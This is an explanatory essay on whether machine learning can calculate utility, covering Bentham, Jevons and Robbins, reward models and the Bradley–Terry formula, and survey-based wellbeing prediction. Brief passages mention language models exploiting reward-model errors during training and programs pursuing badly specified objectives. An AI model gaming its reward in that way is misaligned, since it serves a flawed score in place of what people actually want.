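# Whether machine learning makes utility calculable

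## What stopped earlier attempts to calculate utility?

Utility is a number standing for how good an outcome is for someone. Calculating utility to choose between actions means estimating how much good each action would do for everyone it affects, then taking the one with the highest total. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) gave the idea its classic form, and philosophers and economists have argued ever since about whether anybody could carry it out. Nobody had an instrument for measuring how good an outcome is, an accepted way to compare different goods or different people's shares of them, or a forecast that reached far enough ahead. Machine learning has reopened the question because a program can now learn to score outcomes from examples of human judgment, without anyone writing down a theory of what makes them good.

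### The parts of the calculation

In the fourth chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham explains how a legislator could calculate an act's utility. The legislator starts with one person whom the act affects and lists the pleasures and pains it seems likely to produce in that person, both the immediate ones and those that follow from them. The legislator values each by its intensity, its duration, how certain it is and how soon it comes, then subtracts the pains from the pleasures. After doing the same for every other person affected, the legislator adds up the balances. Bentham did not expect anyone to do all this before every decision. He meant it as a standard to keep in view, and thought that the closer the actual procedure came to it, the more exact the result would be.

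Any later version has the same parts: a list of options, a forecast of each option's effects, a value for each effect, and a rule for adding the values up. When effects are uncertain, the usual rule is expected utility, which is the sum of each possible effect's value multiplied by its probability. Lander University's *The Hedonistic Calculus*, a set of teaching notes, applies this rule to Bentham's quantities. It multiplies a pleasure's intensity by its duration to get its size, then multiplies the size by the probability to get its expected value.

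Suppose a village can pay for either a bus route or a drain, and only two residents, Ana and Ben, would benefit. The bus route has a 0.8 chance of surviving, in which case it is worth 5 to Ana and 1 to Ben. Otherwise it is worth nothing to either. The drain is certain to work and is worth 1 to Ana and 3 to Ben.

- Bus: 0.8 × (5 + 1) + 0.2 × 0 = 4.8
- Drain: 1 × (1 + 3) = 4

So the village should run the bus. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to say where the 0.8, the 5 and the 3 came from, and whether Ana's 5 and Ben's 3 are amounts of the same thing.

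### What the number stands for

"Utility" has had at least three meanings. Bentham used the word for an object's tendency to produce pleasure or prevent pain, a definition that *Bentham's Two Sovereign Masters* (Warren, 2020) quotes at length. In the tradition that follows him, utility means pleasure itself, or how good a person feels from moment to moment, added up over time. In wellbeing surveys it often means life satisfaction, a person's rating of their life as a whole, usually from 0 to 10. In most of modern economics it means preference satisfaction, the degree to which people get what they would choose.

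Pleasure, life satisfaction and getting what one wants can easily differ. The parents of a newborn may enjoy few of their waking hours and still rate their lives highly. A woman who wants her house to go to her sister gets what she wanted when her will takes effect, but by then she is dead and can't feel pleasure or rate her life.

Researchers still shift between different senses of "utility". *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), which assesses the evidence that language models have anything like good or bad feelings, describes an experiment by Ren and colleagues, who fitted utility functions to AI models' choices and called the result "experienced utility". Most of their data were behavioural. They also found that a readout of the models' internal activity predicted preferences almost as accurately as the fitted utilities did (82.9% against 84.6%). That is decent evidence that the networks represent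 preferences internally. Concluding that the models experience anything takes a further argument, which the word "utility" makes it easy to skip.

### Rankings and sizes

Suppose Ana would rather spend a week at the sea than a week at home, and a week at home than a week in hospital. Ordinal utility records only this ranking. Cardinal utility also records how large the differences are. Here are two cardinal scales that both agree with her ranking:

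| | Sea | Home | Hospital | One week at sea, one in hospital | Two weeks at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale 1 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Scale 2 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 18 |

The mixed fortnight beats the fortnight at home on scale 1 but loses badly on scale 2. Ana's rankings of single weeks, however often she gives them, will never show which scale is hers, and her utility can't be added up across weeks without the right scale.

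*Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) restates Gérard Debreu's 1954 theorem that an ordinal utility function can represent preferences if they are complete, transitive and continuous. Preferences are complete if the person can compare any two options, and transitive if, for example, someone who prefers the sea to home and home to hospital also prefers the sea to hospital. Continuous means, roughly, that tiny changes in an option do not make its ranking jump. Completeness is a large assumption, since a person who cannot say which of two lives is better does not satisfy it.

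Measuring how much someone prefers one outcome to another takes more evidence than ranking the outcomes, and in the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get that measure from gambles. If Ana is indifferent between a guaranteed week at home and a gamble with a 40% chance of a week at the sea and a 60% chance of a week in hospital, then home sits at 4 on a scale running from hospital at 0 to the sea at 10. Strictly, that number describes how Ana gambles, and adding it up across weeks assumes that it is also the right number for that purpose. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) identifies this theorem as the theoretical justification for turning human preferences into a function that a machine can maximise. It also lists ways in which real preferences fall short of the theorem's assumptions: they drift over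 time, depend on how a screen lays out the choices, and may not be transitive.

### Measurement: no unit of pleasure

Bentham had no instrument for measuring the intensity of a pleasure, although clocks, calendars and odds covered the rest of his list. In his chapter, he observes that a buyer valuing an estate considers how long the land will be his, how certain he is to get it and how soon. The intensity of the pleasures it will bring "is never thought of", because it depends on what each owner does with the place. *Bentham on Mensuration* (2013) describes him as aware that a legislator has only indirect access to anyone's pleasure.

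William Stanley Jevons, who helped bring calculus into economics, wrote in *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871) that "A unit of pleasure or of pain is difficult even to conceive". He proposed to measure feelings by their effects, as physicists measure gravity by the swing of a pendulum. For Jevons, the effects of feeling appeared in acts of will such as purchases, since every purchase shows that the buyer expected more pleasure from the goods than from the money. He thought that economists already had more abundant and precise data than any other science, in ledgers, price lists and bank returns, and lacked only a method for using them. The modern argument that machine learning makes utility calculable is nearly the same, with clicks and ratings in place of ledgers.

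Jevons could learn only a limited amount from his pendulum, though. A shopper who stops buying tea at a certain price reveals that the last packet was worth about that price to her. This point of balance doesn't show how much pleasure all the tea gave her, which Jevons said he never tried to estimate. He also thought one could seldom or never affirm that one pleasure was an exact multiple of another. Points of balance are enough for a theory of prices, but calculating total utility requires those multiples.

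He was hopeful that pleasure could eventually be measured. He pointed out that the first thermometer makers fixed a point on their scale by leaving the instrument in the sun, yet by his own day physicists could measure temperature to a tiny fraction of a degree. One difference is that two thermometers can be checked against each other in the same bucket of water, and there is no equivalent check for two people's pleasure.

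### Commensuration: one scale for everything and everyone

Commensuration means putting different goods, or different people's good, on one scale. In unpublished papers that Warren reproduces, Bentham argued that money could measure different goods. If a man has no preference between two pleasures, they are equal. Money buys some pleasures, and the pleasure it gives is proportional to its quantity. So money measures the pleasures it buys, and also any other pleasure the man would accept equally in their place.

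The argument fails at the step about proportion. A second thousand pounds usually adds less to a life than the first, so equal sums do not represent equal pleasures. Warren cites the economist George Stigler for the general point that an equality holding for small changes cannot measure a total. The argument also relies on the completeness assumption again, because the man must have an answer when asked which pleasure he would rather have.

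The problem is worse across people. Bentham likened adding up different people's happiness to adding 20 apples to 20 pears (cited in Binmore, 2009, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*). Jevons thought that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another, and that nobody could ever detect the difference if it applied equally to all feelings.

The village example illustrates his point. If we double all of Ben's numbers, he still prefers the drain to the bus and would accept and refuse the same gambles, so his behavior would not change. But the bus now scores 0.8 × (5 + 2) = 5.6 and the drain scores 1 + 6 = 7, so the village should build the drain instead.

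The economist Lionel Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, turned this into a denial that science can compare utility between people. Many English economists of the time argued that because an extra pound matters less to a person the more pounds he has, it matters less to a rich man than to a poor one, so moving money from rich to poor raises total utility as long as production does not suffer. Robbins accepted the premise but denied that it supports a comparison between two people.

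He reasoned that if two observers disagree about whether A prefers one thing to another, they can ask A, or put A in the situation and watch. But if they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, asking does not help, since A and B may each claim to be the more satisfied. A blood test would not help either, because it would measure only their blood. He concluded, "There is no way of comparing the satisfactions of different people".

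People do compare each other's satisfaction, and Robbins was willing to assume that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes, because societies that assume otherwise tend to be unstable. But he objected to presenting that assumption as a finding. No observation could refute a man who insisted that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as anyone else. Calling the man hateful would be a moral objection and wouldn't disprove his claim. Robbins added that even proving that a policy raised total satisfaction would not settle whether anyone ought to adopt it.

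Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, work out when different people's utilities can share a unit. They find that more than one unit may be admissible, and that the choice of unit can change how the same policies rank.

### Prediction: consequences without an end

G. E. Moore stated the forecasting problem in 1903, in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*. An act may change the universe for the rest of time, and the calculation must include all of its effects. But Moore wrote that "our causal knowledge is utterly insufficient" to predict effects beyond the near future. Even careful people look a few centuries ahead at most, and usually only years or days. Choosing the act with better near-term effects therefore assumes that later effects will not make it the worse choice.

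Moore thought the assumption might be true, because the effects of an act seem to weaken over time into minor changes spread over a wide area, while circumstances that would have been the same either way come to dominate. But he said this still had to be proved, and that without the proof nobody has rational grounds for calling one act even probably right and another wrong. Philosophers now call this problem cluelessness.

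Robbins objected that the responses of demand and supply to prices change over time. Someone who knew these responses for every good could calculate the future of the economy only if they stayed constant. He added that no technique could have predicted the inventions that led to the railway. This objection applies to any forecast learned from past records. It is easier to address than Moore's, because anyone can check a five-year forecast after five years.

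### Learning from labelled examples

A machine-learning model is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers. To train one, developers collect examples that each pair an input with a label, such as a photograph with the name of the animal in it, or a description of someone's circumstances with that person's life satisfaction. The training program runs each input through the formula, compares the output with the label, and shifts each adjustable number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It goes through the whole collection this way, often many times. The developers then test the model on examples that weren't used in training. If it does well on those, it has learned a pattern that nobody had to put into words.

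Two examples in Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) show why it is hard to write a program that measures values. If a language model is asked for the sum of the prime numbers below 20, a one-line program can check whether the answer is 77. If the model is asked to explain opportunity cost, there is no definitive correct answer, so the grader has to judge clarity, completeness and helpfulness. Nobody knows how to write a one-line program that checks helpfulness, so developers collect people's judgments about which of two answers is better and use them to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score.

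Bentham's calculation stalled because its user had to write down the value function, including the intensity of each pleasure and pain and how much of one good was worth how much of another. Machine learning removes that requirement. People's ratings and choices substitute for the direct measurements of intensity that Bentham lacked. A model trained to output a single score puts all the goods in its training data on one scale, even if nobody has a theory of how they compare. A world model, which is a learned model of how situations develop, can forecast outcomes from records of past events.

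### Two theses

The first thesis, the measurement thesis, is that machine learning supplies the measurements Bentham and Jevons lacked. *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) states a strong form of it, that preference-learning systems infer comparable quantities from people's choices instead of assuming that different people's utilities share a scale. Robbins would have asked how they can do this, since choices reveal each person's own order of preference, and doubling Ben's utility numbers changes none of his choices.

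The rival view, the relocation thesis, is that learning moves the unresolved choices into the training data, where they are harder to see. Developers still decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick report that the workers who label data for reward models generally get detailed instructions on which styles or values to prioritise, and that developers do not always document how they combine the labels. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), standard reward learning can act like a hidden social welfare function, a rule that turns many people's preferences into one ranking for the group. According to the survey, a newer method without a separate reward model has the same problem because it includes no theory of whose preferences count.

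The measurement thesis is more plausible if learned utilities predict trade-offs that were not in the training data and agree with independent measures, for example if a utility learned from people's choices also predicts their later life satisfaction. It also helps if teams using different labellers and differently worded questions find utilities of the same size, as well as the same rankings, and if the scores stay accurate once someone acts on them. The relocation thesis is more plausible if models that fit their data equally well recommend different actions because of whom the developers asked or how they set the scale. It is also more plausible if the numbers depend on forced choice, a question format that makes people pick one of two options and doesn't let them answer "neither" or "cannot compare".

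More data should help distinguish measurement errors from disagreements about whose judgments to count or which unit to use, because only the errors shrink as labels accumulate. A million more observations of Ben's choices would not settle whether the drain is worth 3 or 6 to him on Ana's scale.

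## What does a reward model's score measure?

Of the tools in current machine learning, a reward model comes closest to the value function that Bentham's legislator had to write down. It gives each response a score. Whether that score is a utility, and what kind, depends on how developers produce it.

### From choices to scores

Developers start with prompts, the questions and instructions that people type into a language model. For each prompt they generate two responses and ask a labeller which is better. Liu, Shi and Sun's 2026 survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example in which the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. The labeller prefers a response that names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source over the response "Jacob Zuma". The reward model learns from that choice but not from the reason for it, which could be the correct name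 or the modest tone.

The wording of the question put to labellers varies. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember facts about their users, 87 participants read pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries and chose the answer in each pair that they would prefer to receive. In other projects, paid workers judge answers to strangers' questions.

To build the reward model, developers usually take a language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next word, and add one that outputs a single score, r. The Bradley–Terry model connects the scores to the choices:

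P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If responses A and B have equal scores, there is a 50% chance that the labeller picks A. The chance rises to 73% if A scores 1 point higher than B, 88% if it scores 2 points higher and 95% if it scores 3 points higher.

Training minimises a loss, which for each comparison is −log P(winner over loser). Suppose the labeller chose the Ramaphosa answer, but the model at first scores it 0.2 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The formula then gives the labeller's choice only a 43% chance, and the loss is 0.85. Training adjusts the model to raise the winner's score relative to the loser's, and the loss falls to 0.31 when Ramaphosa leads by 1 and 0.05 when it leads by 3. Because the model uses the same adjustable numbers for every prompt, it learns features that winning responses share and can score responses that nobody has labelled.

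The developers then use the scores to train a language model by reinforcement learning. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring responses more likely. The program also subtracts a penalty from the score for departing from the language model's earlier behaviour, since a model that changes a lot can exploit the reward model's errors.

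This last step depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that training ideally multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/λ), where r is the response's score and λ is the weight of the penalty. If λ is 0.5, scoring 1 point higher than a rival makes a response about 7 times more likely relative to that rival, and scoring 2 points higher makes it about 55 times more likely. Training also maximises the average score over all prompts, so a gain of 3 on one prompt outweighs a loss of 1 on each of two others. Developers are therefore already using the scores as cardinal utilities, whether or not this is justified.

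The formula is much older than language models. In the 1920s the psychologist Louis Thurstone measured sensations and attitudes by how often people ranked one item above another. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their version in 1952. On a scale of this kind, two weights are one unit apart if someone correctly picks the heavier one 73% of the time, whatever the difference in grams. In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden derived choice formulas of the same family by assuming that people pick the option with the highest utility after a random disturbance is added to each. Economists used these formulas to predict, for example, how commuters would travel.

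### One labeller and three answers

Suppose Ana compares answers A, B and C to the same prompt many times, far enough apart that she forgets her earlier choices. She picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, so A's score is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than C's. A's score is therefore 2 higher than C's, and the formula predicts that she will pick A over C 88% of the time.

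The scores predict that she will pick A over C 88% of the time, though she has not yet compared the two. A ranking would imply only that she will pick A more often than C. If the prediction holds, that is some evidence that the distances between the scores measure something real.

Now suppose Ana picks A over C only 73% of the time, the same rate at which she picks A over B and B over C. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives a test for whether any set of scores can fit such choices exactly. Take the logarithm of the odds for each comparison and add them up around a loop. If exact scores exist, the sum is zero. Going from A to B to C and back to A gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so no scores fit Ana's choices exactly. More data would not help, because the percentages in this example are already exact. Developers could still train a reward model on her choices, and its scores would put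 A about 0.68 above B and B about 0.68 above C. It would then predict 66% for A over B, 66% for B over C and 80% for A over C, when the correct figure for each is 73%.

Ana may have a firm ranking but press the wrong button 27% of the time. The 73% would then measure only how reliably she presses the right button, and her choices would not show how much she prefers one option to another. She may instead judge A against B on accuracy but A against C on tone, so her choices would not reflect a single quantity. Or C's faults may be harder to notice when C is next to A.

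Xing's own explanation is limited attention. In his model, the log-odds of a choice equal the real difference in value multiplied by an attention factor, plus any default tendency, such as a habit of picking the longer answer. The attention factor can vary from pair to pair. A comparison may be "hard because close", meaning the answers are about equally good, or "hard because hidden", meaning one is much worse but few people notice why. In both cases people split almost evenly, so the Bradley–Terry model gives the two answers similar scores.

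Uneven attention can give the wrong answer the highest score. Suppose A is the best answer, B the next best and C the worst. Labellers pick A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, but C's faults are easier to notice next to B, so they pick B over C 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, but the best-fitting scores are about 1.1 for B, 1.0 for A and 0 for C. A language model trained on these scores would learn to choose B over A.

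Single scores fit real data better than this. Xing applied the loop test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. Across 32 models and 15,001 votes that named a winner, 4.2% of the pattern could not be fitted by any scores, compared with about 2.5% expected from chance alone. The misfit is probably real, but single scores capture most of the pattern. Xing cautions that mixing votes from different people and prompts can itself create loops, so the result does not show that attention is the cause.

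### No zero, and a unit made of inconsistency

Adding 100 to the scores of A, B and C changes no prediction, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. Scores for different prompts also have no common zero, since labellers compare responses to the same prompt. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* illustrates this with an owner who can keep or replace an engine. The true reward for keeping it is 1.0 if the engine has low mileage and 0.2 if it has high mileage. Direct preference optimisation, a training method that skips the separate reward model, recovers 0.24 for low mileage and 0.30 for high mileage. It gets the advantage of keeping over replacing exactly right at each mileage, but comparing the two recovered numbers would wrongly suggest that keeping a high-mileage engine is better than keeping a low-mileage one.

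A reward model's score has no meaningful zero point. Although this doesn't matter when picking the best response to one prompt, a zero point is needed to judge whether an experience is good or bad, rather than just better or worse than another. Bentham's legislator needed one to tell pleasures from pains.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, derive the probability that a labeller picks response A over response B by adding random noise to the utility of each and assuming the labeller picks the higher total. This probability depends on the difference in utility divided by the size of the noise. Like most researchers, they set the size of the noise to 1, which makes it the unit of the reward model's score.

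Suppose Ana values A 2 points more than B. In the morning the noise in her choices is 1, and she picks A 88% of the time. Late at night the noise is 2, and she picks A 73% of the time. A reward model trained on her morning choices learns a gap of 2, and one trained on her night choices learns a gap of 1, though she cares about the difference just as much at night and is only less consistent.

People are inconsistent enough when comparing responses to affect a reward model's scores. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 choices after three days and chose the same response again 68% of the time. If each choice were an independent draw with the same odds, that rate would imply an 80% chance of picking the favoured response, or a score gap of about 1.4. The participants had also rated how strong each preference was. They stuck with 74% of their "much better" choices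 and 59% of their "slightly better" ones, so consistency carries some information about strength, although ten people are too few to say how much.

People can also choose consistently between two answers when the difference matters little. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare a pair of answers that are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake with a pair in which one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Labellers would choose correctly nearly every time in both cases, so the formula would assign both pairs similar gaps in score. Real datasets make the problem worse because they usually contain only one comparison of any given pair. The reward model then has to use people's choices between other pairs to estimate how often they would choose each answer.

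They also prove that no training method can always find the best model from choices alone. The problem is the same as in the example of Ana's weeks by the sea. Suppose one language model is better on a medical prompt and another is better on a prompt about style. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt, but one cares more about medicine and the other about style. Their labels are identical, so any method that uses only the labels will produce the same model for both developers, and it will be the wrong model for one of them.

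### Asking how much, and timing the answer

One remedy is to ask people how strongly they prefer one answer over another. Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would pay to swap the worse response for the better one, and collected more than 25,000 judgments. The labellers reported that this took only about 6–10% longer than just choosing the better response. In one comparison with a high price, the worse response was only the text "#NAME?".

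Two experiments then tested whether the prices helped. In the first, labellers priced the differences between two models that disagreed on only three prompts, and separately said which model they preferred overall. Training on prices favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for training on choices. In the second, larger experiment, both kinds of training produced the preferred response about equally often (51.6% with prices, 51.1% without), but when cases were weighted by price, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. The price-trained model did worse on matters of style, as expected if it was giving up small gains for large ones.

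Whitfill and Slocum's results are good evidence that people can report how strongly they prefer something and that plain choices lose some of that information. They are weaker evidence that the reports measure utility, because nobody actually paid and the method assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to the labeller. That assumption is reasonable for small sums, but it was the weak point in Bentham's argument for measuring pleasure in money. To combine labellers, Whitfill and Slocum also rescaled each person's prices to have the same spread, which builds in an assumption about how to compare people.

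Response time is easier to collect, since a website can record it without asking anything. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses a model from psychology in which evidence for one option builds up at a speed equal to the difference in value, plus random variation, until it reaches a threshold and the person chooses. The model reduces to Bradley–Terry if only the choices are recorded. When response times are recorded too, the difference in value can be calculated as the average choice (+1 for one option, −1 for the other) divided by the average time, if the threshold is 1.

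Response times help most when the choice is easy. In this model, people pick the better option 99.8% of the time at a difference of 3 and more than 99.99% of the time at a difference of 6. Telling those rates apart would take thousands of repeats, but the average decision takes half as long at a difference of 6. Sawarni and colleagues prove that estimates from choices alone get exponentially worse as differences grow, while estimates that also use response times get worse far more slowly. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) similarly finds that yes-or-no preferences are not enough for a model to adapt to every new type of person from examples in its prompt, but that adding response times makes this possible.

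The unit still depends on the chooser, because a cautious person has a higher threshold and takes longer over every choice. When the threshold is unknown, Sawarni and colleagues' method recovers only the difference in value divided by the threshold. Their experiments used synthetic and semi-synthetic data.

Results on real data have been discouraging so far. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks each person's choices from quickest to slowest, so that fast people aren't compared with slow ones, and trains the reward model to give quicker choices larger score gaps. With simulated response times, the method matched an ordinary reward model using 61–83% of the data. It performed poorly with real response times from MultiPref, a dataset from 227 crowdworkers. The workers also filled in reasons and ratings for each comparison, which may have obscured any signal in the timing.

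Agreement between labellers worked better, adding 3.0 percentage points on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. Asking labellers whether their preference was clear or slight added only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. But agreement, like consistency, can be high even when preferences are weak, since four people can all agree about a spelling mistake that none of them minds much.

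### Values and mistakes

Even perfect data on everything a person does would not determine their values. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study which reward functions a learner could tell apart with unlimited data, and find that many different functions often fit equally well.

Suppose Ben is walking home from six streets away. One reward function gives him 10 points for arriving and nothing on the way. Another also gives him 1 point for each street nearer and takes away 1 point for each street farther. If later points count as much as earlier ones, every route home earns the same 6 extra points. Both functions therefore rank the routes the same way, and Ben's choice of route can't show which function is right. But if utility means pleasure, only the second function implies that he enjoys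 getting closer to home before he arrives.

Skalse and colleagues consider data good enough for a purpose if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same answer for that purpose. A navigation app could use either function to guide Ben, but the two functions would lead to different answers about how much he enjoys his evening.

That example assumes that Ben is good at getting what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person values, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour.

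Suppose Ana regularly picks a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one. She may value confidence and be choosing well, or she may value truth and be misled by the confident tone. She may even dislike confidence and reliably choose what she dislikes. The last explanation is implausible, but it fits her choices as well as the others do.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists normally do, doesn't help, because some of the absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that Ana values nothing and just has a fixed habit of doing what she does. Another is that she values doing exactly what she does. A third takes a sensible account of her and reverses both her values and her planner, which adds almost no complexity. An assistant that acts on the wrong account may lose at least half as much as it would in the worst possible case. They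 conclude that anyone who infers values from behaviour has to add "normative assumptions", which the behaviour itself can't supply.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that mistakes are random and that they are rarer when the options differ more in value. If Ana regularly favors confident answers by mistake, her mistake is counted as a preference under this assumption, and the reward model learns to score confident answers higher.

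Developers could improve on Ana's hasty choice by giving her an encyclopaedia and another hour, then training on her considered choice. Most people would agree that the considered choice reflects her values better, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about who is being irrational. But that agreement comes from outside the data, so this part of the problem fits the relocation thesis. The developers settle what counts as a mistake when they decide how much time and help to give the labellers.

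### Is reward already utility?

Some writers think reinforcement learning is utilitarian by nature. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that a reinforcement learner is "akin to a hedonistic act utilitarian", someone who judges each act by how much pleasure it produces. The learner and the utilitarian both judge an action by the value of what follows, and both maximise the total over the long run. They also both need a signal from outside morality to tell them what is good, which is reward for the learner and pleasure for the utilitarian. Roff concludes that old objections to utilitarianism reappear as problems in AI safety, such as programs that pursue a badly specified objective.

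Maximising expected future reward resembles utilitarianism only in that both maximise something. A chess program also maximises expected future reward, but its reward doesn't measure anyone's pleasure. Utilitarianism also specifies what to maximise, which is the good of everyone affected. In one of Roff's own examples, a person jumps a queue because it will bring them more pleasure, ignoring the person they push in front of. This is egoism, since a utilitarian would have to count the other person's annoyance too.

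Reward models trained on human choices are further still from utilitarianism. Labellers judge which response is better, not how anyone's life goes. If a landlord asks for help with an eviction letter, the labeller compares two letters for clarity and tone, and how the tenant fares over the next year affects the data only if the labeller happens to think of it. Training also maximises an average over prompts rather than people, so someone who sends a hundred prompts counts a hundred times as much as someone who sends one, and the tenant who sends none doesn't count at all.

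General-purpose reward models often fail to capture even what the user wants. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, existing reward models were right on average only 58.8% of the time about which answer participants would strongly prefer to receive, close to the result of always guessing the more popular kind of answer. A model trained on judgments from other participants in the study reached 72.8%. When the existing models could see the participants' personal details, they favoured personalised answers much more often than the participants did. So the score measures how the original labellers tended to choose, which only imperfectly predicts choices by other people or on other questions.

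Roff could reply that this is a fault of the question, which developers can change. The formula can also be applied to more than chatbot answers. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues showed this in 2020 with the utilitarianism task in ETHICS, a collection of tests of moral judgment. People ranked short first-person scenarios by how pleasant they would be for the person in them, and the researchers used the same formula to train language models to score the scenarios. In this task, utility stands for pleasure. The best model ordered about four-fifths of the ordinary test pairs correctly and about two-thirds of a harder set. In 2022, Mantas Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues trained models to predict which emotions video clips would produce in viewers and which clips viewers would find more pleasant. A year later, Andy Zou and colleagues used the ETHICS pairs to find patterns inside an already trained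 language model that correspond to how pleasant a described situation is.

This reply answers the complaint about the eviction letter, because a model that scores experiences could, in principle, score the tenant's year as well as the landlord's. Roff also says that whether a learner serves any moral value depends on how its designers define the reward, and these experiments support this claim.

A reward model's score still lacks a unit and a zero. Nearly everyone would agree that finding a coin in the street is more pleasant than not finding one, and that a daughter's recovery is better than her death. If a model is trained only on such comparisons, its scores need not differ much more in the second case than in the first. Labellers could show how large the differences are by choosing between gambles, as von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed, or by saying how many dull afternoons they would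 accept to avoid an hour of toothache. They could also compare each experience with dreamless sleep, which would give the scale a zero if one accepts that dreamless sleep is neither good nor bad.

Those answers would still be guesses about how experiences feel. Sighted people may be wrong about how pleasant life is for someone who has lost their sight, and a model trained on their rankings will learn that error, but researchers can ask blind people directly.

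## How well can machine learning predict people's wellbeing?

For decades, researchers have also used large surveys to ask people directly how their lives are going. A wellbeing predictor is a model that learns to estimate people's answers from other facts about them, such as their age, job and health, so the utility it estimates is life satisfaction.

Life-satisfaction ratings suit Bentham's purpose better than a reward model's data. Each rating describes how someone's life is going, using a number on a scale with labelled ends, such as "completely dissatisfied" and "completely satisfied". With an accurate predictor of these ratings, the village could find out how Ana and Ben are doing without asking them.

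### Scoring a prediction

Because a flexible model can memorise its training examples, researchers typically train it on 80% of the respondents and compare its predictions for the other 20% with what those people said. This is called out-of-sample prediction.

The usual score is R-squared, written R². It compares the model's errors with the errors of someone who knows only the average rating:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

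Suppose four people in the test group rate their lives 5, 7, 8 and 8. The average is 7, and guessing 7 for everyone gives errors of 2, 0, 1 and 1, whose squares add up to 6. A model that predicts 6, 7, 7 and 8 makes errors of 1, 0, 1 and 0, whose squares add up to 2. Its R² is 1 − 2/6 = 0.67. A perfect model scores 1, a model only as accurate as guessing the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

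R² is easy to misread because it measures the reduction in squared error, which is larger than the reduction in typical error. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, which is roughly how far a typical rating lies from the average. A model with an R² of 0.30 removes 30% of the squared error, but its errors still have a standard deviation of √0.70 × 2, or 1.67 points, which is only about a sixth lower.

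### A million respondents

*Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* (Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary regression with newer methods on surveys of more than a million people in Germany, the UK and the US between 2010 and 2018. Ordinary regression adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each fact about a person, such as being married or unemployed. The newer methods use decision trees, which sort people into groups by a series of questions and use each group's average wellbeing rating as the prediction for its members. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each grown on a different random sample. Gradient boosting grows trees one after another, and each new tree is trained to predict the remaining errors of the earlier ones.

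They gave each method two sets of facts. The short list holds what researchers normally use, including age, sex, marital status, household income, health, employment and home ownership. The long list holds nearly everything else in the survey, which came to 67 variables in the US and about 450 in Germany and the UK. Oparina and colleagues left out questions about mental health and any that come close to asking for the answer, such as how happy the person is. The R² scores on new people were:

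| | Germany | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, short list | 0.103 | 0.129 | 0.122 |
| Boosting, short list | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.140 |
| Regression, long list | 0.284 | 0.215 | 0.270 |
| Boosting, long list | 0.318 | 0.243 | 0.280 |

Boosting beat regression every time, but by 0.034 at most. Moving from the short list to the long one raised regression's score by 0.09 to 0.18, so asking more questions helped several times as much as switching to boosting. In Germany, boosting's gain on the short list was about as large as the gain from knowing people's health, but in the UK it was only 15% as large. Neural networks, the technology behind language models, typically did no better than regression in early trials, and the researchers dropped them.

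Oparina and colleagues think an R² of about 0.30 is the most that current survey data allow. No model could reach 1, because the same person might say 8 today and 7 next week after a bad night. If each answer consists of a lasting level of satisfaction plus random error, the correlation between two answers from the same people equals the share of variation that comes from the lasting level. Earlier research estimated that correlation at 0.59, which makes 0.59 the highest possible R², about twice what the best models achieve.

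A model with an R² of 0.30 is poor at judging individuals. If predictions and ratings both follow bell curves, the model will correctly predict which of two people gives the higher rating about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The models were more useful for finding patterns. Health, relationships and personality were among the strongest predictors, as earlier research had suggested. Predicted satisfaction stopped rising with household income, adjusted for household size, at about £40,000 a year in the UK and about €50,000 in Germany. It did not level off in the US, although the American survey put everyone above $100,000 in a single band.

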